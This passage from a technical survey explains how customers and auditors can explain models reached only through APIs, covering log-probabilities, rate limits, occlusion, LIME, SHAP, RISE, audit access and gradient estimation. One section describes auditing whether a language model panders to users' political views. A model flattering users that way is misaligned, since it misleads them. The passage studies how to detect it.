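The file format can also affect the score. A phone often stores a photograph sideways in a JPEG file, with a note that gives the correct orientation. Rekognition uses this note to correct JPEG files but does not correct the orientation of PNG files. A customer who covers part of a photograph and saves it as a PNG may therefore rotate it without realising, which may change the score. The customer can control for this by comparing the result with the score of the unedited photograph saved in the same way.

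### Text and log-probabilities

Language-model APIs return text, which the model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some APIs also return log-probabilities for a few tokens. Papers on explaining these models make different assumptions about what the API provides.

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that the customer gets a probability for every label in a classification task. With a large language model, they ask for one of the labels and compute the label probabilities from the next-token probabilities. For example, if the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.70 and "reject" 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, dividing each by their total of 0.90 gives 0.78 for "approve" and 0.22 for "reject".

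This requires a probability for both labels, but an API that lists only a few tokens may leave out "reject". Because the list contains the most likely tokens, a missing token can't be more likely than the last one listed. If "reject" had a probability of 0.20 before an edit, and afterward it is missing from a list whose last token has a probability of 0.01, then the probability of "reject" has fallen by at least 0.19.

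A label made of several tokens is harder to score. An API may list alternatives for each token the model generates, but the probabilities for the second token depend on the first. If the model writes "approved", the customer can't see how likely "approved" would have been after "not". The customer can avoid this by asking for a single-token answer, such as A or B, but the new wording may change the model's decision.

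*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the API returns only text. It classifies methods that need logits as grey-box. Its own method instead trains a substitute model on the language model's prompts and responses.

A customer who gets only text can also estimate a probability by asking the same question many times, if the model samples its answers at random. Suppose deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of "approve" from 0.70 to 0.65. With n answers to each prompt, the standard error of the measured difference is √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / n). The customer needs 700 answers to each prompt, or 1,400 queries in total, for the difference of 0.05 to be twice its standard error. With exact log-probabilities, two queries would be enough. If the model always chooses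 its most likely token, repeating the question gives the same answer, and the customer sees an effect only when the deletion changes that answer.

### Repeatability, upgrades and limits

An explanation that compares scores from many queries assumes that only the edits caused the differences. Zhang and colleagues therefore used deterministic decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token. They ran openly available models themselves, so they could control this setting and knew that nobody would replace the model during the experiment.

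An API customer has less control. AWS describes Rekognition's labelling function as stateless, which should mean that one request doesn't affect the next, but this doesn't guarantee that the same photograph always gets the same score. The customer can measure any variation by sending the unedited photograph several times. If its score varies by 0.2 percentage points, a drop of 0.1 points after an edit means little.

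The company may also upgrade the model halfway through an explanation. Rekognition returns its model's version number with every response, so the customer can discard scores from a different version. Google's client library lets Cloud Vision customers choose between the default "stable" model and the "latest" one, but the response does not include a version number. Sending the original photograph again at the end would reveal most changes.

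Both companies limit how fast customers can send requests. Rekognition returns an error when a customer exceeds the limit, and customers can ask AWS for a higher one. Google Cloud applies its quotas to a whole project, so an explanation program shares them with every other application in the project. For Product Search, a related image service, the limit is 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the 820,000 queries calculated earlier for a search over a generator's code would take over seven and a half hours, and the 30 million queries for a search over pixels would take more than 11 days.

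Google Cloud bills each type of analysis on an image as a separate unit, so finding labels and faces in one photograph uses two units. As of September 2025, the first 1,000 units each month were free. Covering each cell of a 14 by 14 grid in turn takes 197 queries, including one for the unedited photograph, so a customer could explain five photographs a month for free.

### Which methods an API can support

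The table compares what each family of methods needs with what an image-labelling API supplies.

| Method | What it needs | Does the API supply it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation by gradient ascent | The gradient of a unit at every step | No | The backward pass needs weights that stay on the company's servers. |
| Simonyan's map, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | The gradient of a class score | No | The response contains scores but not their rates of change. |
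| DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, LRP, DeepLIFT | A backward pass with changed rules | No | The customer can't change the calculation inside the network. |
| Masks learned by gradient descent | The gradient with respect to the mask | No | Each query scores one mask but doesn't show how to improve it. |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | No | The response contains neither. |
| CAM, attention maps | Feature maps and last-layer weights, or attention weights | No | The service uses these numbers to compute the answer but doesn't return them. |
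| Ablation-CAM | Permission to switch off feature maps | No | The customer can edit the picture but not the activations. |
| Score-CAM | Feature maps as masks, and scores for the masked pictures | Scores only | The masks would have to come from another network. |
| Network Dissection, and *CLIP-Dissect* for hidden units | Activations for many pictures | No | Hidden units don't appear in the response. |
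| *CLIP-Dissect* for output units | The score of each class for every probing picture | Partly | A class has no score for pictures where it is missing from the results. |
| TCAV | Activations and gradients in one layer | No | Both calculations take place inside the network. |
| Adebayo's parameter test | Permission to overwrite the weights | No | The customer can't alter the company's copy of the model. |
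| Gradients estimated from queries | Very small changes in a score | Partly | Rounding and random variation can hide the changes. |
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP, RISE | One label's score for many edited pictures | Yes, while the label is listed | Edited pictures are ordinary inputs. |

The last row contains the main methods that need only queries. Similar methods for language models remove words and need the probability of the answer. Log-probabilities provide this if the answer is among the listed tokens. Otherwise the customer has to estimate it by counting sampled answers.

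### Why companies withhold internal values

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason companies withhold access. Cen and Alur observe that stronger access brings an outsider closer to rebuilding the system from scratch. Zhang and colleagues also mention security and regulatory compliance.

Withholding the weights doesn't fully protect a model. Casper and colleagues point out that some other internal values can be enough to reconstruct weights, whereas sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk. *Language Model Inversion* found that next-token probabilities also contain enough information to recover much of a hidden prompt, which a company may regard as a trade secret. A company that returns only text reveals less, but also makes the model harder to explain for customers who have no interest in copying it.

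A company could compute explanations itself and return a coarse saliency map, which would probably reveal less about the network than a full gradient. Customers could still check the map by submitting an edited picture and seeing how the output changes.

### Queries as the minimum for an audit

Outside auditors often need to know more than an ordinary customer does. Cen and Alur consider whether an auditor should see the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, or the trained model. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model.

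Their main reason is that an auditor can't tell from the other kinds of access how the finished system behaves. Two companies can train on the same data and get models that differ in accuracy or fairness, because other choices during training also matter. An auditor who finds few photographs of older people in the training data has reason to suspect that the model recognises them poorly, but has to test it to find out. Cen and Alur compare this kind of testing to crash-testing a car. An auditor who also has the weights can inspect every part of the model.

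Querying has practical advantages too. It reveals less proprietary information than inspecting the weights, and auditors can reuse the same test after the company changes the architecture. They can also invent inputs for situations that haven't occurred yet.

The ability to invent inputs matters for explanations. Cen and Alur discuss New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's 2023 rules tell auditors to use historical data and allow test data, such as invented applications, only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. An auditor restricted to past applications could compare average scores for men and women, but couldn't delete the name of a women's college from one application and see whether the score changes.

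Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor first states a claim and then works out what evidence could reject it. They don't say queries are always enough. Pairs of edited applications can test the claim that removing the college's name makes no difference, but no number of queries can test the claim that the company took reasonable care during development.

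Around 2017, part of Facebook's post-ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Cen and Alur report that the company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and that the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. They argue that an early audit of the training procedure might have led the company to reconsider the weighting. A gradient-based saliency map could show which features of a post raised its rank, but not why engineers chose that weighting.

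### The case for more than queries

Casper's group argue that an auditor who can only query a model will miss too much. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can establish how the model behaves on all other inputs. A company that knows which inputs the auditor tries can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

An API's output can also depend on parts of the system other than the network. If a label disappears from Rekognition's results, the network's score for it may have dropped only slightly, but enough to fall below the threshold. A refusal from a language model API may come from the model or from a separate filter, and an auditor who can only send prompts may be unable to tell which.

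This is less of a drawback for someone affected by the decision. An applicant wants to know why the whole system rejected an application, and editing the application tests every part together. A gradient through the network might leave out a filter that caused the rejection. But an engineer fixing a fault needs to know which part caused it.

Casper's group give the example of an auditor checking whether a language model panders to its users' political views. The auditor could send pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user claims to be liberal or conservative, but a finite set of pairs might miss the cases where the model panders. With access to activations, the auditor could train a classifier on them to tell the two groups of users apart. If the classifier failed, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers this way.

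The strength of that evidence depends on the classifier, because a simple one may miss information that the model can use. A classifier's success would be ambiguous too, because a model has to represent a user's stated politics to answer a question about them, whether or not it panders. Activations therefore work best alongside queries, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

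They also warn that explanations from edited inputs often mislead, because these methods can fail to identify which features caused the output, and someone who controls the model can manipulate the explanations. Explanations from inside the network can also fail. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same maps for trained and random weights, and Geirhos's group altered networks so that activation maximisation produced misleading pictures. Access to the weights lets an auditor expose some of these failures with tests such as Adebayo's, but it doesn't prevent them.

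The two papers' positions are closer than their conclusions might suggest. Casper and colleagues want more access whenever an audit has to be rigorous. Cen and Alur think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, partly because an audit tailored to every detail of one system is hard to repeat on others. When explaining a model's answer, researchers can use queries to show that changing a word changes the answer, but they need activations to find the hidden units responsible.

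### Wider access without releasing the weights

Casper and colleagues reported that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on queries and limited documentation. They described several ways a company could give auditors more access while keeping the weights on its own servers.

| Arrangement | Does the auditor get activations or gradients? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary API | No |
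| API for fine-tuning (training the model further) | Not from fine-tuning alone |
| Research API that runs the auditor's own calculations | Yes, if the company allows those calculations |
| Mock model for preparing tests, which the company then runs on the real one | Yes for the mock model; for the real one, only what the tests return |
| Secure room at the company, with full access to the model | Yes |
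| Documents, source code and training data | No |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which Casper and colleagues cite, shows that a company can let outsiders run an algorithm that uses a model's weights without giving them the weights. Fine-tuning computes gradients on the company's servers, and the customer gets access to the altered model but not to the gradients.

A research API could return an integrated-gradients map in the same way, or the activations of one layer for 1,000 photographs. An auditor could then use most of the methods in the earlier sections. Deciding which calculations to permit is difficult, because results that look harmless individually could together reveal the weights. Casper's group suggest that developers should be able to object to a particular request and have the dispute adjudicated. They regard designing a flexible and secure API as an open research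 problem.

The mock model reduces the need for repeated access. Auditors receive an imitation of the model and its data, write and debug their tests on it, and send the finished tests to the company. This works well for a fixed calculation such as Grad-CAM, which uses the same steps for every photograph, but less well for exploratory work, where auditors may need an unplanned test after seeing a surprising activation in the real model.

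Auditors can do that kind of exploration at the company's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also recommend borrowing from financial auditing, where contracts require confidentiality and the law restricts conflicts of interest. Developers already accept a similar risk of leaks from their own staff, who often move to competitors and may know more than an auditor would about how to build the model.

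## Saliency from changed inputs: occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE

A customer who can only send pictures and read scores can still find out which parts of a picture matter by removing a part, sending the edited picture and comparing its score with the original's. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE all work this way. They differ in which parts they remove together, what they replace them with and how they turn the scores into a saliency map.

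### Covering one region at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the most likely label became "tennis ball".

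In a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the class score depended most on the wheel. An investigator could have found the wheel just by querying the model, but would have explained the label wrongly by relying on the strongest activation.

In occlusion, the importance of region i is the drop in the score f when the square covers it:

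importance of i = f(whole picture) − f(picture without i)

Occlusion takes one query for each position of the square, plus one for the unedited picture. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) tested it in *RISE* by moving a square of 64 by 64 pixels in steps of eight pixels. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the square has 21 positions in each direction, so a map takes 442 queries.

Suppose a photograph has three regions, A, B and C, and a grey patch can cover any of them. The scores for one class are:

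| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.2 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 |

Occlusion gives A an importance of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, B 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and C 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. These add up to 1.1, but uncovering the whole photograph raises the score by only 0.8. Uncovering A alone adds 0.4 and uncovering B alone adds 0.1, so the remaining 0.3 appears only when both are visible. Occlusion counts this 0.3 twice, because covering either A or B removes it.

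### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid the double counting. The calculation uncovers the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each region adds. In three of the six orders A comes before B and adds 0.4, and in the other three it comes after B and adds 0.7, so its Shapley value is 0.55. B adds 0.1 before A and 0.4 after it, which averages 0.25. C never adds anything and gets 0. The three values sum to 0.8, the full change in the score, and A and B each get half of the shared 0.3.

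The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of regions, |S| is the number of regions in S, and f(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. The fraction is the share of orderings of the regions in which exactly those in S come before region i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) named their version of this SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the values add up to the change in the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

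Lundberg and Lee also checked the values against people's intuitions by asking them to divide the credit in two stories. In one, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earns $5 because only the best result counts. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. Occlusion would give 1, 0 and 0, since the group would still earn $4 without the first man. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This suggests that people find the division fair, but it is not evidence about how faithful the values are for a deep network.

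The three regions required eight queries, one for each combination, and each additional region doubles the number. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 cells and 2⁴⁹ combinations, about 563 trillion. At 1,800 queries a minute, computing the exact values for one photograph would take almost 600,000 years, so SHAP has to estimate them from a sample of the combinations.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to a sample of edited inputs. For a photograph, it works as follows:

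1. A standard program divides the photograph into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. LIME greys out random selections of superpixels and queries the model with each edited picture.
3. It gives each edited picture z a weight π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets.
4. It fits a linear model g, with one coefficient for each superpixel, by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the sample.

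The coefficients are the saliency scores. LIME keeps the explanation short by limiting the number of superpixels it uses, to ten in the paper's photographic example.

The width σ can change the coefficients considerably, and the model's outputs don't show which width is right. If all eight pictures in the three-region example have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.55, 0.25 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. But if σ is so small that only the original and the three pictures with one region missing matter, the coefficients are 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the same as with occlusion.

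KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's main estimation method for arbitrary models, uses the same regression but replaces LIME's weights. A picture with s of the M regions visible gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose s regions from M) × s × (M − s) ]

The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match the scores of the empty and complete pictures. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights yield the Shapley values if the regression includes every combination. With 49 cells, a picture with one cell visible or one cell hidden has a weight of about 0.02, while one with 24 cells visible has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵. KernelSHAP therefore gives the most weight to pictures that are almost complete or almost empty, whereas LIME gives the most weight only to those close to the original.

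In tests on small decision trees, KernelSHAP came close to the true Shapley values with fewer queries than averaging over random feature orders. It can still require many queries for images. To explain a classifier of handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for each 28-by-28-pixel image.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten words for any decision, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf but none of the huskies. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might use. After seeing LIME's maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

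Snow is an easy case because it fills whole patches that LIME can grey out. Ribeiro's group acknowledge that LIME could not explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture. Superpixels also follow the edges in a photograph, so they can split an object's outline between several patches. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, give this as a reason LIME may miss part of an outline or include irrelevant pixels.

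### RISE

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) doesn't need superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko multiply the photograph by thousands of random masks, each of which darkens some areas and keeps others, and query the model with every result. The importance of a pixel is the average score of the pictures in which it remained visible:

importance of a pixel = (1 / (p × N)) × Σᵢ f(photograph × mask i) × (value of mask i at that pixel)

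N is the number of masks, and p is the probability that a mask keeps any given part, usually one half. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many such methods in one framework, notes that the formula is exactly this average only if every mask value is zero or one.

The actual masks have softer edges. Each one starts as a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones. The program enlarges it smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out a 224 by 224 piece at a random position, so the grid lines fall in different places each time. The masks start from a coarse grid because masking every pixel independently would create static that could itself affect the score, and would allow far too many possible masks to sample well.

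In the three-region example, A is visible in four of the eight pictures, which score 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, so RISE gives it their average, 0.7. B gets 0.55 and C gets 0.425. C has no effect on the score, but its value is still positive because it equals the average score of all eight pictures. Regions can therefore be compared within one RISE map, but a single value should not be read as a contribution.

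Sampling adds noise. With 4,000 masks, one pixel might be visible 2,032 times and another 1,968 times. If every masked picture scored 0.5, the formula would give them 0.508 and 0.492, although neither affected the score. Dividing by each pixel's actual count would remove this error, but some noise would remain because the other regions vary too. Petsiuk and his co-authors report that some of their maps are noisy, especially when objects differ in size.

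RISE can still show useful detail. A ResNet-50 classifier gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. RISE's map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and its map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may have included few black sheep.

### D-RISE for object detectors

An object detector returns boxes as well as labels, and the boxes move when parts of the image are hidden. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors but explain only the label, not the position of the box.

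 *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* describes D-RISE as one of the first methods to explain both.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, designed D-RISE to use the same random masks as RISE with a different score. For each masked picture, the detector proposes many boxes, and D-RISE compares each proposal with the detection under investigation by multiplying three numbers:

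similarity = (overlap of the two boxes) × (similarity of their class probabilities) × (objectness)

The overlap is the intersection over union, the similarity of the class probabilities is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and objectness is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the similarity is their product, 0.68. The mask's weight is the highest similarity among the proposals, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of the masks.

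Because the user specifies the box and label, D-RISE can also produce a map for an object that the detector missed. In one photograph, the detector did not report a backpack, but the map for "backpack" still highlighted the straps. This suggests that the detector responded to the straps and failed at a later stage.

In another test, the researchers trained a detector on photographs with a coloured dot at the corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot.

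D-RISE requires more detailed output from an interface than RISE does. It uses the full list of class probabilities for each box, and it works best with the many proposals that detectors usually discard before returning results. A customer who gets only final boxes, each with one label and a confidence, could multiply the overlap by the confidence instead, but the service would not return a box if a mask pushed its confidence below the threshold.

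### Can LIME and SHAP explain a model behind an API?

LIME and KernelSHAP both treat the model as a function that takes an edited input and returns a number. For LIME, Ribeiro's group define that number as the probability of a class "or a binary indicator", so the method can run even on an interface that returns only a label. These descriptions contradict the claim by Carnemolla and colleagues in *UNBOX* that LIME and SHAP "cannot operate in black-box settings" because they require more than class probabilities. *UNBOX* itself reads one class probability for each picture it sends, which is all that LIME needs.

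The disputed sentence can be read more charitably, since it ends a passage on attribution methods in general and is true of those that use gradients. Its other criticism, that these methods cannot describe what a whole class responds to, is fairer. LIME explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro's group also proposed a way to choose a varied set of predictions to explain, but the user must already have suitable inputs, whereas *UNBOX* creates its own.

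Cost is a more serious obstacle for an API customer. The table gives the number of edited inputs that researchers used for each explanation.

| Method | What the researchers explained | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | ImageNet photographs, in the *RISE* tests | 441 |
| LIME | ImageNet photographs, in the *RISE* tests | 1,000 |
| LIME | Product reviews, in Ribeiro's tests | 15,000 |
| KernelSHAP | Handwritten digits | 50,000 |
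| RISE | ImageNet photographs, with VGG16 | 4,000 |
| RISE | ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 | 8,000 |
| D-RISE | Photographs of everyday scenes | 5,000 |

A customer can make fewer queries by using larger regions, but the map then shows less detail. With ten regions, KernelSHAP needs only 1,024 queries to cover every combination. The resulting map would show that the top left of a photograph matters, but not whether the network relied on an animal's ear or the sky behind it.

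Missing scores also limit what a customer can learn. If the service in the three-region example hides any score below 0.55, the customer sees a score of 0.9 when A and B are both visible and no score otherwise. Replacing the missing scores with zero gives A and B equal Shapley values of 0.45, although A contributes more than twice as much as B.

An interface that returns only labels causes the same problem. Editing smaller regions helps, because some combinations will then fall on each side of the threshold and LIME can estimate how often each region changes the label. This usually takes many more queries than it would with scores.

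### What stands for an absent region

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing a region means replacing it with a baseline. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, RISE uses black, and LIME greys out each superpixel it removes. If the model reacts to the baseline, the explanation mixes the effect of losing the region with the effect of adding the baseline.

Petsiuk and colleagues report from their *RISE* tests that a classifier may confidently label an oval part of a photograph "balloon" when it appears on a plain background. Blurring avoids sharp edges like the oval's, but a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings. In the three-region example, if the score were 0.6 with A blurred, instead of the 0.2 it gets with A grey, occlusion would give A an importance of 0.3 instead of 0.7.

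SHAP defines absence in a more principled way. In theory, f(S) is the average score over the values the missing features could take, given the visible ones. Computing this average requires a good model of how inputs vary, so Lundberg and Lee approximate it by assuming that features are independent and filling the gaps with values from other inputs. If the model is also roughly linear, they can use the average value of each missing feature.

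The independence assumption can produce impossible inputs. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's age and years of employment. To remove the age of a 60-year-old with 35 years of employment, SHAP may insert the ages of other applicants, including some aged 22. The training data contains no 22-year-old with 35 years of employment, so the model's score for this input may mean little. An API customer has no access to the bank's training data and has to supply data on other applicants.

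Shapley values are unique only for a given set of scores f(S), and each baseline produces its own scores. The uniqueness proof therefore doesn't determine which baseline to use. A customer can repeat an explanation with two or three baselines and trust only the findings that persist, but this takes two or three times as many queries to the model.

Random variation in an API's scores affects occlusion most, because each region's importance depends on a single comparison. RISE averages about half its scores for every pixel, so small fluctuations largely cancel out. LIME's result can also change with its random sample, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. Running LIME twice with different samples is a simple check for this. A model's owner can also manipulate explanations that rely on edited inputs.

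### Comparisons between methods

Petsiuk's group compared methods by deleting pixels in order of importance, the test that Wang's group later used for Score-CAM. They also inserted the most important pixels first into a blurred copy of the photograph, where a high score is better. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
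| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did better than Grad-CAM even though Grad-CAM had access to gradients and activations. But RISE used 8,000 queries per photograph and LIME used 1,000, so their results are weak evidence of which would do better with the same number of queries.

Cai and Wunder gave every query-based method 5,000 queries. They too deleted pixels in order of importance, but they measured the average share of its original confidence that the model lost, so a higher score is better. For each ImageNet photograph, they replaced the deleted pixels first with a blurred version of the image and then with random values.

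| Method | Access | Blurred replacement | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Deleting pixels in random order | None | 0.40 | 0.74 |

RISE does better than LIME with the blurred replacement and slightly worse with random values. Random values also make it harder for a good explanation to stand out, because deleting pixels in random order then removes 74% of the confidence on average. Cai and Wunder's method, which estimates gradients from queries, scored 0.80 and 0.91, the best of the query-based methods in both columns.

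Neither study could check the maps against a known right answer. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) could calculate how much each variable mattered, because they used models that predict whether a logical formula is true. In formulas where making a variable true can also make the result false, KernelSHAP identified the most important variables in less than 4% of cases at every size they tested. Another method of estimating Shapley values did so in 15% to 40% of cases, and their own tool, B-ReX, in 34% to 78%.

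These figures depend on what counts as the right answer, which here was each variable's responsibility. A variable's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before changing this one affects the result. B-ReX estimates responsibility and SHAP doesn't, so B-ReX had an advantage. The baseline may also have hurt KernelSHAP. If zero stands for both "false" and "absent", KernelSHAP automatically gives every false variable an importance of zero, even when that variable determined the result.

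### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer from an attribution how changing one feature would change the score. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would improve the decision. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score's change from the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

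Two models with a single feature show why completeness is a problem. Suppose the feature's baseline value is 0 and its present value is 2. The first model's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the present value, and keeps rising. The second model's score also starts at 0, but it rises to 1.5 when the feature is 1, then falls to 1 at the present value and keeps falling. A complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, because both scores differ from the baseline score by 1. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether raising the feature further would increase or lower the score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

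Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. Its specificity is the probability of correctly keeping a true hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting a false one. Both are calculated for the least favourable model. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for each. The theorems imply that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing.

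The same difficulty can arise when a user removes a feature entirely. In another of Lundberg and Lee's stories, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, which looks like evidence of sickness. But removing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5. If the score for both symptoms were 0, both Shapley values would be 0, although removing either symptom would still change the score by 5. Bilodeau's group cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

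The theorems require a model flexible enough to have different shapes near the input and far from it, which neural networks usually are. They don't apply to linear models, where the attributions do show how the score responds to changes in the input. Because the theorems cover the worst case, they don't show how often the methods mislead users of ordinary trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyzed randomly chosen polynomials and ran experiments on eight datasets, and they report that the methods can fail on average too.

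Occlusion, RISE and LIME are not complete in general, so these theorems don't cover them, but they still aren't reliable guides to every change. Occlusion correctly measures what happens when a particular patch covers a particular region, but a user who wants to know what happens if the region becomes slightly brighter needs a different query.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, that adding up one number per feature cannot represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring groups of features can represent them. The three-region example has a similar problem. The Shapley values predict a score of 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65 when only A is visible, but the true score is 0.5. An explanation that also scored A and B as a pair could report 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for having both.

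Another objection is that attributions can mislead readers about which variables are related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and several gradient methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome.

Whether this is a fault in the methods depends on the user's question, though *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats it as one. Suppose a model estimates an object's brightness by subtracting the background light from a camera reading. The background light alone gives no information about the object, but the model uses it, so an auditor should want to see it in the explanation. Such a variable could mislead a doctor looking for causes of a disease.

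Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help can resubmit the application with several higher incomes and compare the scores. This needs no gradient, baseline or attribution, and with a few features it takes only a handful of queries. A photograph has too many pixels to test separately, so whoever queries the model still has to decide which regions to change and how.

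## Estimating gradients from queries or from a substitute model

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE hide whole regions of a picture. A customer who wants a gradient can estimate it by making smaller changes and measuring how much the score shifts relative to each one. The customer can also compute exact gradients on a substitute model, but these may not apply to the model behind the API.

### Changing one value at a time

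The simplest estimate is a finite difference, the one-pixel-at-a-time method from the first section. With a step of h, it is:

entry i of the gradient ≈ (score with value i raised by h − original score) / h

A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values. Estimating the full gradient takes one call for each value, plus one for the original score that all the comparisons share. At ten calls a second, these 150,529 calls take about 4.2 hours.

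The estimate is exact only if the score changes at a constant rate over the step. For the score x² at x = 1, where the true gradient is 2, a step of 0.1 gives (1.21 − 1) / 0.1 = 2.1. Measuring the score on both sides, at 1.1 and 0.9, and dividing the difference by 0.2 gives exactly 2. For the photograph, measuring on both sides takes 301,056 calls.

A smaller step would also reduce the error, but rounding limits how small the step can be. If a pixel's gradient entry is 0.0001, even a step of 0.1 changes the score by only 0.00001. Rounding the score to four decimals usually removes that change, so the estimate is 0.

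Sometimes rounding exaggerates the change instead. A score of 0.872945 rounds to 0.8729, but raising it by 0.00001 makes it round to 0.8730. The estimate is 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, ten times too high. Because every comparison uses the same original score, every pixel with an entry of 0.0001 gets this inflated estimate, while every pixel with an entry of −0.0001 gets an estimate of zero.

### Changing every value at once

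Changing all the values together has a larger effect on the score. If all 150,528 gradient entries have a size of 0.0001 and the customer moves each value up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the small effects cancel. The score still typically changes by about 0.00001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.004, which is large enough to show in four decimals. The customer then has to work out how much each pixel contributed.

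Random-direction estimators do so by averaging over many noisy copies of the picture. Let z = x + ε be a copy of the picture x with random noise ε, and let π(z | x) be the probability density of z for that picture. The average score of the copies is:

J(x) = ∫ f(z) π(z | x) dz

Only π depends on x here, so differentiating J requires the gradient of π but not of f. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, we can replace ∇π with π × ∇ log π. This gives the log-likelihood identity:

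∇J(x) = ∫ f(z) ∇π(z | x) dz = average of f(z) × ∇ log π(z | x)

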